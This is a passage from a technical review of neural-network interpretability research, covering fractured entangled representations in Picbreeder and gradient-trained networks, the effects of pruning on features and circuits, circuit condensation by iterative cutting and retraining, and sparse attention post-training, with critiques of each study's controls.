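Kumar and colleagues used their two skull networks to form a more general hypothesis about order, that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a fractured entangled representation, however good the output is. They use this term for the internal organisation of the network trained by gradient descent. It is fractured because the network computes one concept in several unconnected places, such as the left and right sides of the skull, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. In a unified factored representation, each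 concept appears once and can change separately.

Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a neuron's activity over all positions can be drawn as a picture. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the Picbreeder network and persists, but it appears only at the output of the other network. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the other network distorted the picture. The same contrast appeared for a butterfly and an apple.

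A rotation of the features could make an orderly network look disordered. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by plotting the main directions of variation in each layer instead of single neurons. The trained network looked only slightly tidier. Changing the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes, also preserved the skull's structure in the Picbreeder network and broke it in the trained network.

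Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order in which structure appeared. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and only later the skull, which inherited the earlier structure. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start. They speculate that language models have a similar problem because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus. They doubt that a hand-designed curriculum would fully solve this, because it would require billions of arbitrary decisions about what to teach first.

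The comparison can't isolate the effect of order, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Picbreeder's algorithm also starts with tiny networks and adds neurons and connections over time, and people chose which pictures survived. In earlier work, the same kind of algorithm produced larger, more bloated networks when it aimed directly at a finished picture. Aiming at a fixed target may therefore matter more than using gradient descent, but that experiment changed the whole search, not just the order of the pictures.

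Two later studies found tidier features without changing the training order. Do and colleagues kept the Picbreeder network's characteristic sparse wiring, reset the other weights to random values and trained them by gradient descent. Many of the resulting features were symmetric, though the result depended heavily on the training settings. When they pruned similar neurons from networks of different depths, reusable parts were most common at one particular depth for each picture and much rarer in shallower or deeper networks. Some of the apparent effect of training history may therefore come from the architecture.

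In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who had worked on the original comparison, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second, small network to compress the activity of the first, and penalised the first for activity that the second could not reconstruct. On the butterfly image, this gave visibly more regular neurons. The penalty was zero for 1,000 steps, rose until step 5,000 and then stayed constant to step 50,000. This warm-up was meant to let the network start fitting the picture, but the penalty remains in the final objective, so the more regular neurons are not evidence that the schedule helped. They do suggest that ordinary training can find such features without a long evolutionary history.

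The networks are also tiny, and each one generates a single image. For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd patterns of failure as evidence. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, but nobody can tell from the answers alone whether its arithmetic had become unified or just had fewer gaps.

To test the effect of order directly, an experimenter could train networks with a fixed architecture by gradient descent, using the skull's ancestors as a curriculum. One group would learn the ancestral pictures in their original order, a second would learn them in random order, and a third would see only the skull. All three would train for the same total number of steps and finish with the same long period on the skull. The experimenter could then score each hidden neuron by the correlation between its activity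 and the mirror image of that activity, which is 1 for perfect symmetry. If the first group had clearly more symmetric neurons than the second, order would explain at least part of the difference that Kumar and colleagues found.

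## Pruning a network that is already trained

A designer can choose the order of the training data only before training starts. Many people who want an inspectable network already have a trained one, and pruning it takes far less compute than training a sparse network from scratch. But the trained network's features have already formed, and most of the timing experiments suggest that a constraint applied this late will change little.

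### Units and clusters in pruned image classifiers

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered whether pruning might make units easier to interpret by clearing away clutter, squeeze several concepts into one unit, or do neither. They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, by repeatedly removing 20% of the remaining weights, rewinding the rest to their values from early in training, and retraining.

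To decide whether a unit was interpretable, they compared the pixels where it fired most strongly with pixels that people had labelled with a concept, such as a texture or an object. A unit passed if the shared pixels made up more than 5% of the pixels in either set. This test is lenient. If the unit fires on 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, ten shared pixels are enough.

The number of interpretable units stayed about the same through eight cuts, which left 16.8% of the weights, and then fell along with accuracy. Pruning never increased the number of interpretable units. After ten cuts, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable at the start still were, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept, so roughly 56% had kept their original concept. Pruning may not have caused the changes in the rest, because every round also retrained the network almost from the beginning.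 A dense network rewound and retrained in the same way would show how many units change without pruning.

Other researchers have looked at connections instead of units. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided each network's neurons into 12 groups and measured how cleanly the groups separated:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

W is the total absolute weight of the connections that leave group Xᵢ, and vol is the total connection weight of all the neurons in it. If a group's neurons have a total connection weight of 20, and 2 of that leads outside the group, the group adds 0.1 to the sum. A lower n-cut means the groups are less connected to each other, relative to their total connection weight.

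Sparse networks are easier to split regardless of what they have learned, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again. Fully connected networks pruned to 90% sparsity typically split more cleanly than their shuffled copies. Pruning did not give small convolutional networks this advantage over their shuffled copies.

A clean split does not show that the groups mean anything. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), includes networks that memorised random labels for images of pure noise, which contain no features for a person to recognise. After pruning, these networks split as cleanly as networks trained on pictures of clothing, with an n-cut of 1.88 for four groups in both cases.

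### A pruned vision transformer and its dense control

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether cleaner weights come with simpler decisions. The main experiments used DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies photographs. Zhang pruned it to 70% or 90% sparsity, mostly with Wanda, a method that ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. Zhang then trained the pruned networks for two more epochs with their masks fixed, and trained a dense control for the same number of epochs.

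Zhang looked for class circuits, which are sets of nodes that reproduce the network's decision, right or wrong, on whether an image belongs to a given class while every other node is held at its average activation. Zhang also limited the LayerNorm rescaling that can make a weak circuit look strong.

Circuits also had to be equally faithful before Zhang compared their sizes. The measure was Cohen's kappa:

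κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For each class, Zhang trimmed every network's circuit to the smallest size that reached the same κ, which measures agreement with the network beyond chance. If a badly damaged network assigns a class to only 10 of 100 images, a circuit that never assigns that class agrees with the network 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0.

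The table shows the results for Wanda with further training on labels.

| Measure | Original | Dense control | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap (n-cut of shuffled copies minus n-cut of the network) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above original | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of surviving weights in the circuit | 22.8% | not compared | 24.2% | 24.9% |
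| How well single neurons identify a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

Pruning made the weights much more modular but did not make the circuits smaller. The pruned circuits, including those in networks trained to imitate the original instead of learning from labels, took up 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more of the network's 74,160 nodes. That adds about 420 to 620 nodes to roughly 11,000, and circuits of either size are too large for a person to read.

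The circuits had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. They still made up at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before pruning. Most of the added modularity came from the pattern of missing weights. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among the surviving positions, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

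In a comparison of the original network, a 70% sparse network and a control that was trained further but not pruned, extra training alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 points, and pruning added another 0.58. The score for single neurons fell from 0.853 in the original to 0.773 in the control and 0.791 in the pruned network, so the extra training caused the drop and pruning slightly reduced it. Without the control, the drop would have looked like damage from pruning. Across measures of neurons, SAE features and maps of influential pixels, extra training had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% sparsity in 10 of 14 comparisons.

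The evidence that pruning does not shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Zhang's error bars reflect variation between 100 classes, not between repeated training runs, so a difference of half a point could be particular to these networks. However, none of the alternative settings gave a clear decrease, and neither did a second vision transformer. The results of the circuit search also depended on the order of the images. On 20 classes, one 90% sparse network's circuits were 1.46 points larger than the original's when the images were shuffled, and 6.1 points larger when all the images of the class came first.

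The circuits contain the weights each class depends on. Zhang pruned the network to 70% without further training, then restored only the deleted weights inside one class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, summed over classes, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For the American alligator class, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit brought it back to 92%.

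Zhang suggests that a network trained under sparsity can organise its computation around the constraint, while pruning removes weights after the computation is organised. This would explain why the weight-sparse language models of Gao and colleagues have small circuits and the pruned transformers don't. Two experiments would test the idea: training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, and pruning it gradually with substantial retraining. The retraining matters because a network can't reorganise much in two epochs at a low learning rate with a fixed mask.

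### Which features survive

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* examines language models pruned in one step without retraining. The researchers trained one SAE on each original model and another on its pruned version. They counted a feature as surviving if it had a mutual nearest neighbour in the second SAE, at the usual threshold of 0.7. The table compares the fifth of features that fire least often with the fifth that fire most often.

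| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest features that survived | Most frequent features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7, 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7, 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64, 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 50% | 64, over 1 million | 22.5% | 0.1% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, the survival rate of features fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent fifth. The researchers suggest that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones.

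Several of these models barely worked after pruning. A perplexity of a million means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of one in a million, and it matters little which features survive in such a model. But the pattern also appears in Llama at 30% sparsity, where perplexity rose by less than a fifth, so damage to the model can't fully explain the pattern.

The SAEs' starting weights are a more serious concern. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds matched on only 2–4% of features, while SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models matched on 50–80%. The researchers take this difference as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning. However, they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models. If both SAEs started from the same random weights, features that hardly moved during training would match because of their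 shared starting point. Training updates a feature in this kind of SAE mainly when it fires, so features that rarely fire would move least and seem to survive pruning best. Repeating the comparison with different seeds for the two SAEs would test this.

Another of their results fits this explanation. Removing the best-matched features changed the model's predictions no more than removing the worst-matched ones, with a difference of at most 1.2%.

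An SAE trained on the original model can also reconstruct the pruned model's activations well even when the pruned model no longer predicts text, so low reconstruction error can be misleading. On Gemma 3 1B, an existing SAE left 1.1% of the variance in activations unexplained before pruning and only 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights, but the pruned model's perplexity was about 34,000.

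### Condensing one behaviour by cutting and retraining

Pruning a trained network can shrink its circuits if the procedure targets one behaviour and lets the network adapt after each cut. Senthil Kumar (2026) did this in *Circuit Condensation* with eight language models of up to 4 billion parameters. The method removes edges, which are connections between components, instead of individual weights. Each attention head and each MLP (the block of neurons that follows the attention heads in a layer) is a component. GPT-2's graph has 2,041 possible edges, and the largest graph has 43,993.

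Each test prompt comes with a corrupted version that has a different right answer. An open edge carries the sending component's output a on the real prompt, and a closed edge carries its output ã on the corrupted one. With z = 1 for open and 0 for closed, the input to a component is

Σ [z · a + (1 − z) · ã].

The procedure starts with every edge open and repeats four steps:

1. **Rank:** estimate from gradients how much each open edge matters to the behaviour.
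2. **Prune:** close the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. **Retrain:** train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for up to 500 steps, so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities. The original weights stay fixed.
4. **Accept or restore:** keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour is within 5 percentage points of the starting value and perplexity on a separate set of prompts has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, go back to the last accepted state and try a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%.

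This is an adaptive tightening schedule that takes large steps while the network can tolerate them and smaller ones near the point of failure.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on each model, which gives 32 settings, with three seeds per setting. One behaviour was indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 30 of the 32 settings, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one found by the strongest method that leaves the weights unchanged. The reduction averaged 8.1-fold overall, with about 18-fold for indirect objects and for repeated patterns, 5.1-fold for matching verbs to subjects, and 2.7-fold for completing Python documentation.

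The same loop without retraining gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights rather than from a better search. The benefit was specific to the chosen behaviour. After condensation for indirect objects, a standard search found a circuit for that behaviour with a median of 16 times fewer edges, while circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size. Inspecting several behaviours may therefore require running the procedure separately for each one, producing a different model each time.

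A computer can test every subset of a small circuit's edges, which is impossible for a large circuit. A circuit with 13 edges, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar tested every subset for 19 circuits and found that in 11 of them, no smaller subset was good enough. The largest excess was in a circuit with 12 edges, where three were sufficient.

### Whether the number of cuts matters

Senthil Kumar also tested the route directly, comparing the adaptive loop in each setting with three shorter routes to the same number of edges. One used five cuts and re-ranked the edges each time, one used a single cut, and one kept a random set of edges. The table gives the median accuracy, from one seed per setting.

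| Edges in the final circuit | Settings | Adaptive loop | Five cuts | One cut | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | 7 | 0.965 | 0.450 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| 17–200 | 10 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.533 | 0.250 |
| More than 200 | 15 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.823 | 0.479 |

The routes started from the same model and ended with the same number of edges, so comparing them gives unusually direct evidence that the schedule of a late constraint can matter. At 16 edges or fewer, neither shorter route came within 5 points of the adaptive loop in any setting. Above 200 edges, five cuts did about as well as the loop, winning in six settings, losing in eight and tying in one. The pruning example with two copies of one input showed the same dependence on the budget.

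The routes did not all get the same amount of retraining. The shorter routes had up to 2,000 steps after each cut, or up to 10,000 in total for five cuts. The adaptive loop had up to 500 steps per attempted cut and often stopped early, and Senthil Kumar does not report its total. Gemma 3 1B started with 3,537 edges and ended with three on two of the behaviours, which takes at least 20 cuts of 30%. That gives a rough limit of 10,000 steps if the loop accepts every cut. A lack of retraining therefore probably doesn't explain why five cuts failed, but it could partly explain why the single cut failed, since that route had at most 2,000 steps.

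The edge counts also favoured the adaptive loop, because each was the smallest at which that loop had succeeded. But the shorter routes were given the right count in advance and did not have to preserve performance on other text. A fairer test would fix the edge counts beforehand, give every route the same total number of steps, and use several seeds. Adding a route with 20 cuts but only one ranking, made at the start, would show whether the benefit comes from small steps or from re-ranking the edges after each one.

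Comparing the edges that each route kept would show whether routes with equal accuracy had found the same circuit.

Joint training sometimes produces a smaller circuit than gradual cutting. Senthil Kumar also trained the edge switches and the adapter together under a sparsity penalty, with no separate cuts. This method produced an acceptable circuit in only 12 of 32 settings, but five of those circuits were smaller than the adaptive loop's. For indirect objects in GPT-2, its circuit had 5 edges, compared with 58 for the loop's. The search covered few penalty settings, so the results may understate what joint training can do.

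### Sparse attention after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a constraint to the whole model instead of one behaviour. They added a gate to each attention link between two positions in the text, then trained GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to keep as few gates open as possible without exceeding a target loss τ. The training objective was

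(expected number of open gates) + λ · (loss − τ).

The multiplier λ automatically falls when the loss is below the target, which gives sparsity more weight, and rises when the loss is above it, which lets the model recover. During the OLMo run, the loss jumped at about step 100,000, and the pressure towards sparsity eased without anyone intervening. Like the accept-or-restore rule, this sets the pace of the constraint by how well the model is performing.

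GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its attention links active, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo ended with 0.44% active, and its loss rose only from 2.24 to 2.29. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on a given prompt. When the task was to copy a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61.

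Zhang's results suggest giving more weight to the reduction in heads than to the reduction in links. The models had lost more than 99% of their links, so we would expect their circuits to have fewer links. All the heads were still available, but each task used fewer of them, with one exception. When Draye and colleagues ranked heads by average importance over many prompts, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to name a later year. They suspect it uses different circuits for different prompts.

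Draye and colleagues did not compare their sparse models with dense models given the same extra training, which lasted 1.2 million steps for GPT-2 and 400,000 for OLMo. They also did not compare the self-adjusting penalty with a fixed one, so the effect of the schedule is unknown. They leave open whether sparsity during the original training would produce different circuits.

### Whether the smaller circuit describes the original model

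Retraining changes the model, so the small circuit it produces belongs to the changed model, while people may want to understand the original. A search through fixed weights does not have this problem.

The condensed circuits are fairly close to the original model. They chose the same answer as that model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. Their edges also mattered in the original model. A standard circuit extracted from it contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size.

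The adapter trains only on output probabilities, so the condensed model may produce the same outputs as the original by a different method. The best check is indirect object identification in GPT-2, where earlier researchers had assigned roles to 26 attention heads. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of those 26. A circuit of equal accuracy from the original model had 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. Condensation removed many heads with no known role, but it also left out nine of the 26 in the published explanation.

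The heads that condensation dropped include three of the eight backups, which take over when the main heads stop working. Someone who studied only the condensed circuit might underestimate how well the original GPT-2 would perform with its main heads disabled.

The condensed circuit fits the published explanation better than the original model does. When Senthil Kumar swapped an intermediate signal between prompts, the explanation correctly predicted the new answer in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit and 64.5% for unmodified GPT-2. Retraining seems to have produced a tidier version of the mechanism, so the condensed circuit illustrates the published algorithm well but doesn't fully account for GPT-2's behavior.

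A more practical test is whether a circuit can predict the original model's mistakes. Senthil Kumar measured this as the probability that a circuit is less confident on a randomly chosen mistake than on a randomly chosen correct answer. The condensed circuits scored a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the original model. Without the size limit, circuits from the original model scored 0.981, so the larger circuit is the better choice for predicting the original's errors if analysing it is feasible.

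If people will use the retrained model itself, its quality matters more than its differences from the original. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, although the procedure had limited the rise on its own test prompts to 5%. A designer should therefore measure the loss of quality on text that was not used to accept or reject cuts.
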